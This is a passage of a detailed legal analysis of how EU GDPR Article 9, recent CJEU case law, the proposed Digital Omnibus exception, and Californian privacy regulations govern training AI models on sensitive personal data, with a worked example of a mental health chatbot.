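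Under Article 7(3), people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The developer must then stop using the data and, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them, delete or anonymise them. Training done before the withdrawal remains lawful. But if the model has memorised some of the data, deleting the dataset does not remove every copy.

Consent is practical for a developer that has a list of patients or account holders. It is close to useless for one that has copied three million forum posts written under usernames, because the developer cannot contact most of the people who wrote them. Those who do consent can do so only for their own data. If a woman's messages mention her multiple sclerosis and her sister's depression, her consent covers only the information about herself.

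### Data that people have made public

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that "are manifestly made public by the data subject". This is the most attractive exception for anyone who collects text from the web, but it covers only data that people publish about themselves. The CJEU also reads "manifestly" strictly. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it required the controller to check that the person explicitly intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

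Much information is visible online without meeting that test. A friend may have posted a photograph of someone in hospital, a platform may have made profiles public by default, or a clinic may have left a patient list on an unprotected server. Under the draft guidelines, researchers who use social media should therefore examine the platform's settings and verify that users had to choose to publish, understanding the consequences. In one of the EDPB's examples, psychologists want to study young adults' well-being using health data from public profiles. They can rely on legitimate interest and Article 9(2)(e), because the platform publishes nothing until the user changes a setting. They also pseudonymise the data, notify the users and let them object.

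The cyclist's forum has no such setting. She posted her diagnosis on a page she knew anyone could read, which is probably a clear enough choice to make it public. The answer would be different if only members could read the forum when she posted and its operator later opened the archive to everyone.

The CJEU considered the legal effect of publicly disclosing sensitive data in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had not given his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile but received advertisements aimed at gay people. He later mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether that remark allowed Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

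According to *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), the CJEU's official summary of the ruling, Meta could not use Schrems's remark about his sexual orientation as permission to process other data about it, such as data from other companies' apps and websites, and to analyse them for advertising. The judges thought that Schrems might have made the orientation itself manifestly public, but left that for the Austrian court to verify, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*. The campaign group that Schrems founded, noyb, reports in *CJEU* that he argued his remark came years after Meta had processed the other data and could not justify that processing retrospectively.

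The exception therefore covers only the information a person has published, not everything on the same subject. A company can't use the cyclist's post to justify training a model on her pharmacy orders or her private messages about the same illness. It would also struggle to defend a prediction about how fast her illness will progress, since she has published nothing about that.

The exception also does not determine how a developer may use the published statement itself. Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General in the case, thought that a public statement makes a person's sexual orientation "manifestly public" but does not permit its use for personalised advertising, according to Euronews (2024). A developer that meets the Article 9 test must still show under Article 6 that its interest in training outweighs the interests of the person who made the statement. This is easier to show for a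 study of how patients describe fatigue than for a model that identifies sick people for insurers.

A team studying one platform can read its privacy policy and check its settings, but it cannot do this for each of the millions of sites that a crawler visits. For this reason, a separate exception has been proposed for scraped data.

### Public interest, health care and public health

Four of the ten exceptions rarely cover training. They concern duties under employment and social security law (b), the vital interests of someone who cannot consent (c), non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim (d), and legal claims (f). A trade union might use the exception for non-profit bodies to train a tool that sorts its members' queries, but it could not give the membership records to a software company to train its own model, because the exception forbids disclosure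 outside the union without the members' consent.

Article 9(2)(g) covers processing that is necessary for "reasons of substantial public interest". A company relying on it must point to an EU or national law that allows the processing, is proportionate to its aim and provides specific safeguards. It is not enough that the company's model would be useful to society. For example, if a law authorised a public health insurer to analyse claims for fraud, the insurer could train a fraud detector on those claims as far as the law allowed. A start-up that wanted to use the same claims for its own product would need a law that covered the start-up. The AI Act contains a narrow rule of this kind for detecting and correcting bias.

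The health care exception, Article 9(2)(h), covers preventive medicine, diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. The processing needs a basis in EU or national law or in a contract with a health professional. Under Article 9(3), someone with a duty of professional secrecy must also carry out the processing or take responsibility for it. A doctor who runs a patient's scan through a diagnostic model can rely on this exception. Training the model is harder to justify under it, because training does not treat the patients whose scans are used and mostly benefits later patients. A hospital that adjusts a tool for its own wards could argue that this is part of managing a health service, but a manufacturer that collects scans from forty hospitals to build a product for sale has a much weaker case.

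Article 9(2)(i) allows the use of sensitive data for public health, such as to protect people from epidemics or keep medicines and medical devices safe. It also requires a law with safeguards, including professional secrecy. A medicines regulator might rely on it to train a model that finds unexpected side effects in doctors' reports. A company that sells a wellness app could not rely on it, even if its users became healthier, unless a law gave the company a public health task.

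### Scientific research

Article 9(2)(j) allows processing that is necessary for scientific research, but again only on the basis of EU or national law. Researchers must also follow Article 89(1), which requires safeguards and, where the research permits, the use of anonymous or pseudonymised data. A laboratory therefore needs a legal provision beyond the GDPR itself, such as section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act or section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act, both of which the EDPB lists as examples.

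These national rules differ. The National Law Review calls research on health data the most controversial of the GDPR's conditions and notes that practice is inconsistent between countries. In Germany, for example, the interest in the research must outweigh the person's interest in privacy. Further rules govern access to medical records for research.

Recital 159 of the GDPR asks for a broad reading of "scientific research" that includes technological development and privately funded work. Many AI companies describe what they do as research, so the limits of the term matter a good deal. In its draft guidelines the EDPB proposes six factors:

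- The work follows a systematic method, normally with a hypothesis or a stated objective.
- It meets the ethical standards of its field.
- Others can check and criticise it, and the team shares its results.
- Qualified researchers, or people they supervise, work independently.
- The work aims to increase society's knowledge and well-being, even if it also serves a commercial interest.
- It could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

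If a project meets all six criteria, the controller can presume that it is scientific research. Otherwise, the controller has to justify the label. In one of the Board's examples, a fictional start-up studies bias in generative AI. Its work qualifies because it works with a university, wins a grant, submits its plan to an ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. It may still use the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to improve its marketing does not qualify, because the retailer publishes nothing and learns nothing of wider interest.

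Most commercial training resembles the retailer's project more than the start-up's. A company that fine-tunes a product on customer data and keeps the method secret would have trouble with the third factor and probably the fifth. The guidelines are not yet final, so the factors could still change. The consultation closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

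Genuine researchers have two other advantages. First, Article 5(1)(b) presumes that research is compatible with the purpose the data was first collected for, so a university can reuse suitable data without a separate compatibility test, though it still needs an Article 9 exception for the new project. Second, where no law provides such an exception, researchers can ask for what the EDPB calls broad consent. Patients might agree to oncology research before anyone has designed the particular studies, but a request that mentioned only "scientific research" would be too vague. The researchers must make up for the missing detail with safeguards such as independent review and regular updates on each project.

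If a company collects conversations for a study and later wants to train a commercial product on them, the presumption no longer applies, and the company needs an exception that covers the product. The law is less clear when the study itself produces a model. The company could argue that the model is a research result, which it may sell, while a regulator might see the sale as a further use of the participants' data. The company's position is much easier to defend if the model is anonymous.

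### Duties that remain

An exception lifts the ban in Article 9, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The principle of purpose limitation requires a developer to decide what the data are for before collecting them, and normally to test whether any new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) makes the sensitivity of the data a factor in that test. A clinic that recorded consultations to produce notes for its doctors can't assume that it may also use the recordings to train a speech recogniser.

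Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. In *Schrems*, the CJEU held that this principle prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained to target advertising, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. The same principle applies to training. A developer that keeps every conversation indefinitely because more data might improve the next model is taking a considerable risk. It would do better to test how much each additional batch improves the model and stop adding data when the gain becomes small.

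Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, including large-scale use of special categories. The developer must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and state how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the developer must consult the data protection authority under Article 36 before starting the processing. The authority then normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend this by up to six more.

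The GDPR also limits how the model is used. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Under Article 22(4), a company may not base such decisions on special categories of data unless it has explicit consent or a law on substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. The other eight exceptions are not enough. A university could lawfully train a model on health records under a research law, but without one of those two grounds, a bank that bought the model could not use it to reject applicants automatically because of their illnesses.

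A company can't always avoid this rule by leaving the last step to somebody else. Noguera's *Introductory Note* describes a December 2023 ruling about a German credit agency, in which the CJEU held that producing a score to predict whether someone will repay their debts is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

Article 83 sets two levels of fines. Breaking the ban on special categories can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to violations of the basic principles, the rules on legal bases and consent, and people's rights. For a missing impact assessment or poor security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of turnover, again whichever is higher. At the upper level, a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €20 million, while the limit for a company with a turnover of €2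 billion is €80 million. Authorities set the actual amount case by case and must consider, among other things, which categories of data were involved and whether the company acted intentionally.

In *ZQ*, the CJEU held that a controller sued for compensation must prove that it was not at fault, and that the amount depends on the damage, not on how badly the controller behaved. If a model was trained on millions of people's data, even small individual awards could add up to more than a fine.

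### A mental health chatbot

Suppose a company in Dublin runs a chatbot for adults with anxiety and depression. It has 200,000 users in the EU and wants to train the next version of its model on their conversations.

Nearly all of these conversations contain health data. Even a message about the weather shows that its author uses a mental health service, and by the reasoning in the Grindr cases that alone may make it health data. Some users will also mention their religion or sex life. The company should therefore treat the whole collection as special category data.

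The company could consider a contract, legitimate interest or consent as its legal basis under Article 6. A contract is a poor fit, because the chatbot can answer a user without training on her words. Legitimate interest is possible in principle, but the company would also need an exception under Article 9, and most of those are easy to rule out. The users wrote in private, so they haven't made their data public. No law gives the company a task in the public interest or in public health. The health care exception might cover some of the service if psychologists with a duty of secrecy supervised it, but training a new product isn't treatment for the users whose conversations it uses. A research exception would require a suitable national law and a real study, perhaps with a university. That leaves explicit consent, which can also serve as the legal basis under Article 6.

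The company must ask for this consent separately from its terms of service and from any consent it needs to run the chats. People who refuse must get the same chatbot. The setting should be off by default. The request should state plainly that the company will train a model on what users write about their mental health, who will read the conversations, and how long the company will keep them.

According to the EDPB's draft guidelines, being a patient does not in itself prevent someone from consenting freely, but researchers should not rely on consent from people whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it. By the same reasoning, the company should not ask for consent when a user has just described a panic attack or suicidal thoughts, and it should leave out users it has reason to think cannot decide freely.

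If 30,000 users agree, the company has a lawful way to use what they wrote about themselves, although they may differ from those who refuse, for example by being less severely ill. The company still has no consent from the other people its users mention. When a woman writes that her husband has started drinking again, for example, her message may contain his health data. The company should remove such passages or alter them so that nobody could reasonably identify the person described. Strictly speaking, even a filter that does this processes that person's data, and none of the ten exceptions clearly covers that step. The change to the GDPR now under negotiation might help, but in December 2026 the company has to accept some legal risk or discard far more text than it would like.

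Before training starts, the company needs the following paperwork.

| Document | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Why the company needs real conversations and not invented ones, the risk that the model repeats them, the position of relatives and friends, and the measures against each risk |
| Consent records (Article 7) | Who agreed, when, to which wording, and who has withdrawn |
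| Privacy notice (Article 13) | The purpose, legal basis, recipients and storage period, and the rights to withdraw and to complain |
| Record of processing (Article 30) | The kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, security measures and deletion dates |
| Contracts with processors (Article 28) | The duty of cloud hosts and labelling firms to follow instructions, keep the data confidential and delete or return them afterwards |
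| Appointment of a data protection officer (Article 37) | An adviser with expert knowledge of data protection, compulsory here because the company's core business involves health data on a large scale |

The company should replace account names with codes before training and store the key separately, though the conversations remain personal data. It should also test the finished model for memorisation by trying to make it reproduce particular conversations.

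Six months later, a user withdraws her consent. The company must remove her conversations from the dataset and leave them out of future training. If its tests give good evidence that nobody could extract her data from the current model, it can probably keep using that model. Otherwise it may have to retrain. It can limit the cost of retraining by doing it on a regular schedule, each time leaving out the data of everyone who has withdrawn consent.

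The company may later want the model to estimate each user's risk of suicide and automatically close the accounts of people it classifies as too ill for the service. Losing access to support while at risk of suicide could well be a significant effect under Article 22. Consent to training would not cover this decision, so the company would also have to obtain explicit consent to it and give users a way to reach a human being and challenge the result. Having a trained person make the decision instead would be simpler, and safer for the users.

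## Sensitive data collected unintentionally from the web

A company that copies a large part of the web to train a model will collect special category data even if it does not intend to, and Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception designed for that situation. Courts and regulators have suggested different ways to deal with the problem. The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for such data. The EU's governments agreed on a version of it in October 2026, but the European Parliament has not yet settled its position.

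### Why the existing exceptions fall short

If a company crawls two billion pages, and one in a thousand reveals an identifiable person's health, religion or sex life, it collects two million such pages. A filter that caught 95% of them would still leave 100,000. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, some of these pages would remain.

The company cannot ask unknown authors for consent, and it probably lacks the legal basis required to use the exceptions for research or substantial public interest. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public probably covers the cyclist's own post about her illness but not her sister's post about it, and the company cannot tell the two apart without examining both. Under the mixed-data rule of *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, even one sensitive post that no exception covers can bring the whole collection under the ban.

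Taken literally, the GDPR would therefore prohibit almost any general language model built from European web pages. Most of the arguments below are attempts to avoid that result while keeping the ban on processing sensitive data.

### Search engines and *GC and Others*

The CJEU faced a similar problem with search engines in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), decided in September 2019. Four people had asked Google to stop listing certain pages in the results for their names. One page was a satirical montage about a politician's private life, one named a man as a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and the others concerned a criminal investigation and a conviction for sexual assaults on children. Google refused, and the French data protection authority rejected their complaints.

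Search engines index millions of sensitive pages without consent, so a strict reading of the ban on processing sensitive data would have made them illegal. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court that checking every page in advance was neither possible nor desirable. The judges held that the ban applies to a search engine, but only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A search engine lists pages when someone types a person's name, so it must check whether a listing is lawful when the person named asks it to. It must then remove the link unless an exception applies or the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

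Developers of language models would like the same treatment as search engines, but they have a weaker case for it. Like search engines, they copy pages that others wrote, cannot read them all first, and could offer to act on request. However, people can find out what Google lists about them by searching for their own names, while few will ever learn that a training set contains a page about them. Google can also remove a listing in seconds, whereas a developer may be unable to remove a memorised passage from a model. Finally, the Court gave weight to search engines' role in helping people find information, and a company training a product for sale can't claim that role so easily.

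### The ChatGPT taskforce

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The EDPB then set up a taskforce so that national authorities investigating ChatGPT could coordinate. The taskforce's May 2024 report gives preliminary views because the investigations were still open.

The taskforce divided the process into collection, filtering, training, prompts and outputs, and looked at the legal basis for each stage. It said that OpenAI needed an Article 9 exception to process special categories of data, and that people had not manifestly made their data public just because it appeared on a publicly accessible page. But it conceded that nobody can examine scraped data case by case. It asked companies to filter out special categories when choosing what to collect and, immediately after collection, to delete any that got through.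 OpenAI would have to prove that its filters worked.

This advice is sensible but doesn't explain what makes it lawful to process the remaining data. If a filter misses the sister's post, the developer has still processed health data without an exception that allows it. The taskforce also warned that developers cannot excuse a violation by claiming that compliance was technically impossible. Seven months later, the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which did not address special categories of data.

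### The Cologne ruling

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked for an injunction after Meta announced that the training would start on 27 May. Users could object or set their posts to private.

The judges accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest because the posts were already public, Meta said it removed direct identifiers such as full names and phone numbers, and users had been told in time to object. They also accepted that the posts would include special category data, so Meta had to show that Article 9 did not bar the processing.

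The court applied the exception for data manifestly made public to what users had posted about themselves. The exception did not cover posts about other people, such as one naming a friend who is in hospital, so the court drew on *GC and Others*. It reasoned that Meta was not seeking out sensitive facts about those people, and that the ban would take effect only when one of them asked Meta to remove the data, so Meta could train on the data until then.

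After losing, the association still had considerable doubts about the legality of the training, with good reason. The CJEU devised its rule for search engines, and Article 9 does not make the ban depend on a request. The court also held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that the ban applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information. A user's friend in hospital, for example, gets no notification from Meta and so has no reason to make a request.

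The exception for public data applies only if the person clearly chose to address the general public, but Facebook made new users' posts public by default until 2014. Someone who wrote about her depression there in 2012 may never have chosen to make the post public, so the exception may not cover it.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than its publicity suggested. The court made only a summary assessment in interim proceedings, where German law allows no further appeal. A court hearing the full case could decide otherwise or refer the question to the CJEU.

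### Checks before publication: *Russmedia*

Six months later the CJEU was much stricter with a different kind of website. In August 2018 somebody had placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely offering a woman's sexual services and showing her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

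In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), the Court held that the marketplace and the person who placed the advertisement were joint controllers for the personal data in it. Acting quickly on a complaint was therefore not enough. Before publishing, the operator must use suitable technical and organisational measures to identify advertisements that contain special category data, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is not that person, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person described gave explicit consent or that another exception applies. The operator must also try to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. Szpunar had advised against treating the marketplace as a controller for the advertisement's content.

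The judgment does not mention training data, and a developer could fairly argue that its position is closer to Google's than to the marketplace's. Unlike a crawler, a marketplace receives advertisements one at a time from people it can question. Publishing a woman's phone number beside an offer of sex also harms her immediately, while a copy in a training set may never harm anyone.

Even so, *Russmedia* makes the Cologne reading harder to defend. The Court did not accept that a business handling other people's content in bulk may wait for complaints, and it assumed that software can identify sensitive material in advance. A developer chooses which sites to crawl and what to keep, so it has more control over its dataset than a search engine has over the web. Present law probably requires a developer to filter before training and to act on requests afterwards. It is still uncertain whether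 doing so makes it lawful to process the sensitive data that remains.

### The proposed exception, step by step

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to remove the uncertainty. Its Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9(2), as point (k), for processing special category data while developing or operating an AI system or model. A new Article 9(5) would set the conditions for using this exception. The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, which represents national governments.

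First, the developer must take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting such data. It might leave patient forums and dating sites out of the crawl and scan the rest with a classifier. Point (k) would presumably cover this scan, which none of the ten existing exceptions clearly covers.

Second, if the developer finds special category data in its datasets or model despite these measures, it must remove the data. This is usually easy in a dataset, because deleting the sister's post means deleting a line in a file.

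Third, if removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer may keep the data but must protect them from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties. This step is mainly for trained models. The accompanying recital gives the example of memorised data that can be removed only by re-engineering the model. If the model can repeat the sister's post, the developer might train it to refuse questions that would elicit the post, or filter the post from its outputs, and would seldom have to retrain the model without it.

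The taskforce had ruled out technical impossibility as an excuse, but the third step would let developers lawfully keep the data on grounds close to that. This is the main concession to developers, and it could greatly affect the person concerned, whose diagnosis, for example, could lawfully stay in the model as long as it was not disclosed.

The conditions may be less strict in practice than they appear. The exception depends on them, so a developer that filters carelessly could not rely on it and would violate Article 9 with every sensitive page it kept. But a developer has to remove sensitive data only once it identifies them, so a company that stops looking after the first filter will find little to remove. To prevent this, regulators would have to treat continued testing as one of the required measures.

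Point (k) would lift only the ban in Article 9. The drafts do not change Article 10, so point (k) would not cover data about criminal convictions collected in a crawl.

### How governments narrowed it

The Council of the EU's first drafting suggestions, published in February in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), left the Commission's wording of the exception unchanged. By the draft of 22 June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), governments had narrowed the exception considerably, so that point (k) covered only "incidental and residual processing". Data are incidental if the developer was not looking for them, and presumably residual if they remain after filtering.

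A company that crawls news sites and forums for ordinary English and keeps a few thousand diagnoses that its filter missed could use the exception. A company that crawls patient forums to build a medical assistant could not, because it wants the diagnoses, and it would need one of the ten existing exceptions. The June recital likewise rules out the exception for a developer that uses people's voices or images in a way that goes beyond their mere presence in the data.

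That recital also limits the exception, which should not cover special category data that people provide to an AI system, or that the system acquires directly, while it is in use. A chatbot provider therefore could not rely on point (k) for the illnesses its users describe, and the mental health company in Dublin could not rely on it for messages about a husband's drinking. Recitals do not bind courts, but a regulator would probably follow this one.

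The June draft also requires developers to document their assessment and monitor whether their measures work, which makes it harder for them to avoid looking for sensitive data.

Governments did not adopt the June draft. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT, the Council took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. Governments reached agreement on 21 October under the Irish presidency. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the agreed text allows special category data in training data only if their presence is incidental and residual, and that a company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

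The table sets the versions side by side, with the October column following Cornelißen's summary.

| | Commission, November 2025, and Council draft, February 2026 | Council draft, June 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Special category data processed in developing and operating AI, unless the purpose requires them | Only incidental and residual data, in development and "technical operation" | Only incidental remnants, not data collected on purpose |
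| Duty on finding them | Remove | Erase without undue delay | Delete |
| When the developer may keep them | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is technically impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort | Deletion is technically impossible |
| What the developer must then prevent | Use in outputs and disclosure to third parties | The same, and further processing or use for other purposes | Appearance in outputs and disclosure to third parties |

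### Legitimate interest for AI

The Commission also proposed Article 88c, which covers the legal basis that a developer needs in addition to an Article 9 exception. Under this article, developing and operating AI may be a legitimate interest "where appropriate", unless another law explicitly requires consent or the interests of the people concerned override the company's, in particular if they are children.

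As safeguards, the article would also require developers to minimise data when choosing sources and when training and testing, tell people more about what they do with the data, and give everyone an unconditional right to object. One safeguard in the Commission's text would protect people "against non-disclosure" of data left in a model. The Commission plainly meant "disclosure", but the mistake was still there in June.

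A recital adds factors for the balancing test. A company's case is stronger if the processing benefits society, for example by detecting bias, and if people could reasonably expect it. The case is also stronger if the company respects technical signals that a site's content should not be used for AI, and if it takes measures to stop its model from repeating training data.

Regulators already accept much of this. Opinion 28/2024 accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI models, and the Cologne court accepted it for Meta. The article would mainly make it harder for an authority or court to hold that commercial training is not a legitimate interest.

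According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), a compromise of 10 June deleted the provision. The draft of 22 June added a recital to much the same effect, which would have carried less weight than an article. By October the article was back, renumbered 88 bis.

The right to object has changed too. noyb's *AI* (2026) points out that the October text refers to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR. That right is conditional, since someone objecting to training must normally give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Cornelißen notes that the right would apply to AI whatever the legal basis, which extends it slightly, but people who have given consent can already withdraw it. The larger problem for scraped data is that neither version helps someone who does not know that a developer has copied a page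 about them.

### The dispute over the change

noyb calls the October agreement a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies' interests would prevail automatically, that the rule would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company and posts they wrote decades ago, and that the large American platforms would gain most because they hold the most data. It also complains that the Commission made no assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

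The claim that processing would become lawful automatically is overstated. Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because that test is part of legitimate interest. noyb's objection to the breadth of the phrase "in the context of" AI is stronger. Almost any business software may soon contain an AI component, and a company that analyses its customers with a language model would have a statutory argument that a company using a spreadsheet would not.

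Some governments made a related objection. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought the provision broke with the GDPR's principle of not writing rules for particular technologies. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data. She also reports that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, joined noyb in opposing what critics call a blanket permission for AI training.

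The data protection authorities were less hostile to the exception for sensitive data than to other parts of the package. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected most strongly to the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Governments later dropped that plan, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides that appears to summarise the opinion, lists a need for clarity about the scope of the exception for sensitive data in AI. The June draft partly meets that request by limiting the exception to incidental and residual data.

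Supporters mostly cite competitiveness. According to Ströbele Romero, Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Others who want simpler rules are unhappy with the result. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the omnibus has moved in entirely the wrong direction. White also cites Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, who thinks the Commission's provisions on AI training create more problems than they solve.

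noyb writes that Germany supported the October agreement, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Germany had wanted an impact assessment and, according to Cornelißen, better protection for trade secrets. Shortly before the vote, it was still proposing to exempt certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR, so its vote was hardly a protest against AI training.

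Most of this debate concerns legitimate interest. The proposed exception for sensitive data has attracted less attention, although it would change the law more. Developers can already rely on legitimate interest for training, but no existing exception covers medical diagnoses that a filter fails to remove from the data.

There is a good case for the narrower form of the exception. Nobody who crawls the web can obey the ban, so it gives careful developers no advantage over careless ones. Under point (k), compliance would at least depend on the quality of the developer's filter. But the exception would disadvantage people whose illnesses someone else has mentioned online. They could no longer argue that the developer should never have had the data. In return they would get a promise that the model will not repeat it, which would protect them only as far as developers can keep that promise.

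### Where Parliament stands

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees share the file. On 25 June 2026 they published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments.

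Salla's fellow negotiator, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, takes nearly the opposite view, though the two have to produce a single text. Kaljurand has said that she won't compromise on data protection and can't imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. Salla accuses the social democrats of not wanting to change the GDPR at all.

Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission only after that. In March 2026, national leaders asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of that year, but this package will miss that deadline. Any part of the exception could still change.

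A developer that crawls the web in December 2026 must therefore follow current law. If the exception is adopted, it would probably not excuse earlier collection, though it might cover a dataset that the developer still holds and has filtered to the new standard. Companies have a reason to build those filters now, because the taskforce asks for them and *Russmedia* suggests that the CJEU would too.

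## What Californian law requires when sensitive data are used for training

A Californian business does not normally need consent or a special exception to train a model on sensitive personal information. It must tell people what it is doing, keep the use proportionate, and stop some uses if a person asks. Since January 2026, it must also assess the risks before it starts. These duties do not apply to publicly available information, so they mostly affect companies that train on data about their own customers and employees, or on data they buy.

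### The right to limit

Section 1798.121 of the Civil Code lets people tell a business to use their sensitive personal information only for certain permitted purposes. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, the business must then stop all other uses as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days. It must also pass the instruction on to service providers and contractors that use the data for those other purposes.

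Making a request should take little effort. The business can't require people to open an account, and can ask only for the information it needs to find their records. The business may let people allow some uses, such as training, and refuse others, as long as it also offers a single option that limits all of them. After a request, it must normally wait 12 months before asking the person to change their mind.

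The rule that Prighter reproduces requires a business to advertise this right through a conspicuous link in the header or footer of its homepage. But a business that uses sensitive information only for permitted purposes need not post the link or accept requests. Each business decides for itself whether it qualifies for this exemption, so its users may never learn that it made that decision.

Section 7027(m) of the regulations lists the permitted purposes:

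- providing goods or services as an average consumer would expect, such as using someone's location to give directions
- dealing with security incidents
- resisting fraud and other illegal acts
- protecting people's physical safety
- short-term uses, such as showing an advertisement that does not depend on a profile
- performing services on behalf of the business, such as processing payments or storing data
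- checking the quality or safety of a product, and improving a service or device
- any processing that is not for the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer

The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose.

### Is training a permitted use?

The list does not mention training, so a business has to fit training under one of these descriptions. Improving a service is the most natural choice. If a voice assistant mishears people with a speech impairment, its developer can improve it by training it on their recordings. The agency gives the example of a car rental company that uses customers' driver's licenses to test its text recognition software. This example concerns testing, not training, but a company that finds errors this way will usually want to correct them by training the software on more licenses.

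However, the exception covers improving "the service or device", which suggests one that the business already offers. In another of the agency's examples, an employer that uses biometric data to control access to secure areas may not use the data "for unrelated purposes, such as the development of commercial products". That example illustrates the exception for resisting fraud, so it does not directly restrict the exception for improving a service, but it suggests that the agency would not readily accept product development as a permitted use.

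Opponents of training can also argue from the wording of the statute. Section 1798.121, as reproduced in Justia's *Consumers’ Right to Limit Use and Disclosure of Sensitive Personal Information* (2022), permits four of the eight "business purposes" that the CCPA defines elsewhere. The four include improving a service but not internal research for technological development, which the drafters of Proposition 24 could have included. A developer would reply that almost any improvement involves some research. Both provisions make sense if a business may keep improving a service that people use, but must let them refuse the use of their sensitive data for research towards anything else.

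Developers of general language models can plausibly invoke the exemption for processing that does not aim to infer characteristics, but the exemption is less useful to developers of recommendation systems. A model that suggests diets based on medical records is built to draw conclusions about its users. A regulator would more likely consider that purpose than accept an argument that training only finds patterns across many people and that the model infers nothing about anyone until someone runs it. That argument would allow a retailer to train a pregnancy predictor on the purchases of women who had told it to limit its use of their data, provided it never ran the predictor on those women.

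Training that improves a service people already use is probably permitted, but training an unrelated product probably is not. Chatbots are less clear, because a provider that trains its next model on users' conversations could call that model an upgrade of the same service, while a critic could call it a new product. A provider can largely avoid the question by letting every user keep their chats out of training.

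It is also unclear what a business must do with a model it trained before receiving the request. The regulations require the business to stop using the information, but do not mention models. Under AB 1008, AI systems can contain personal information, which supports the view that a business is still using someone's diagnosis if it runs a model that has memorised it.

### When training needs consent

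Section 7002 of the regulations sets a separate rule that applies to all personal information, whether or not anyone makes a request. A business may use personal information for purposes that match people's reasonable expectations, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. Any other use requires consent, which people can normally withdraw at any time. Training that meets neither condition therefore requires an opt-in, although California's law relies mostly on opt-outs.

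People's reasonable expectations depend on their relationship with the business, the type and amount of data, how the business obtained the data, how clearly it explained its purposes, and whether people can see that other companies are involved. For example, the agency thinks users would not expect a flashlight app to collect location data.

Another of the agency's examples is close to machine learning. A company collects information from customers to provide cloud storage, then uses it to develop an unrelated face recognition service. The agency calls the link between the two purposes weak, which counts against compatibility, so the company would probably need its customers' consent. The agency considers the link strong if the company uses the same information to repair a fault in the storage service, so the company would have a much better case for that use.

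Even when people expect or have consented to a purpose, a business may not use more data than that purpose requires. The business must consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to people, and safeguards such as encryption or automatic deletion. For example, a company that trains a crash detector for cyclists may need records of speed and sudden braking, but it probably does not need to know where each ride began.

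### Notice, sale and deletion

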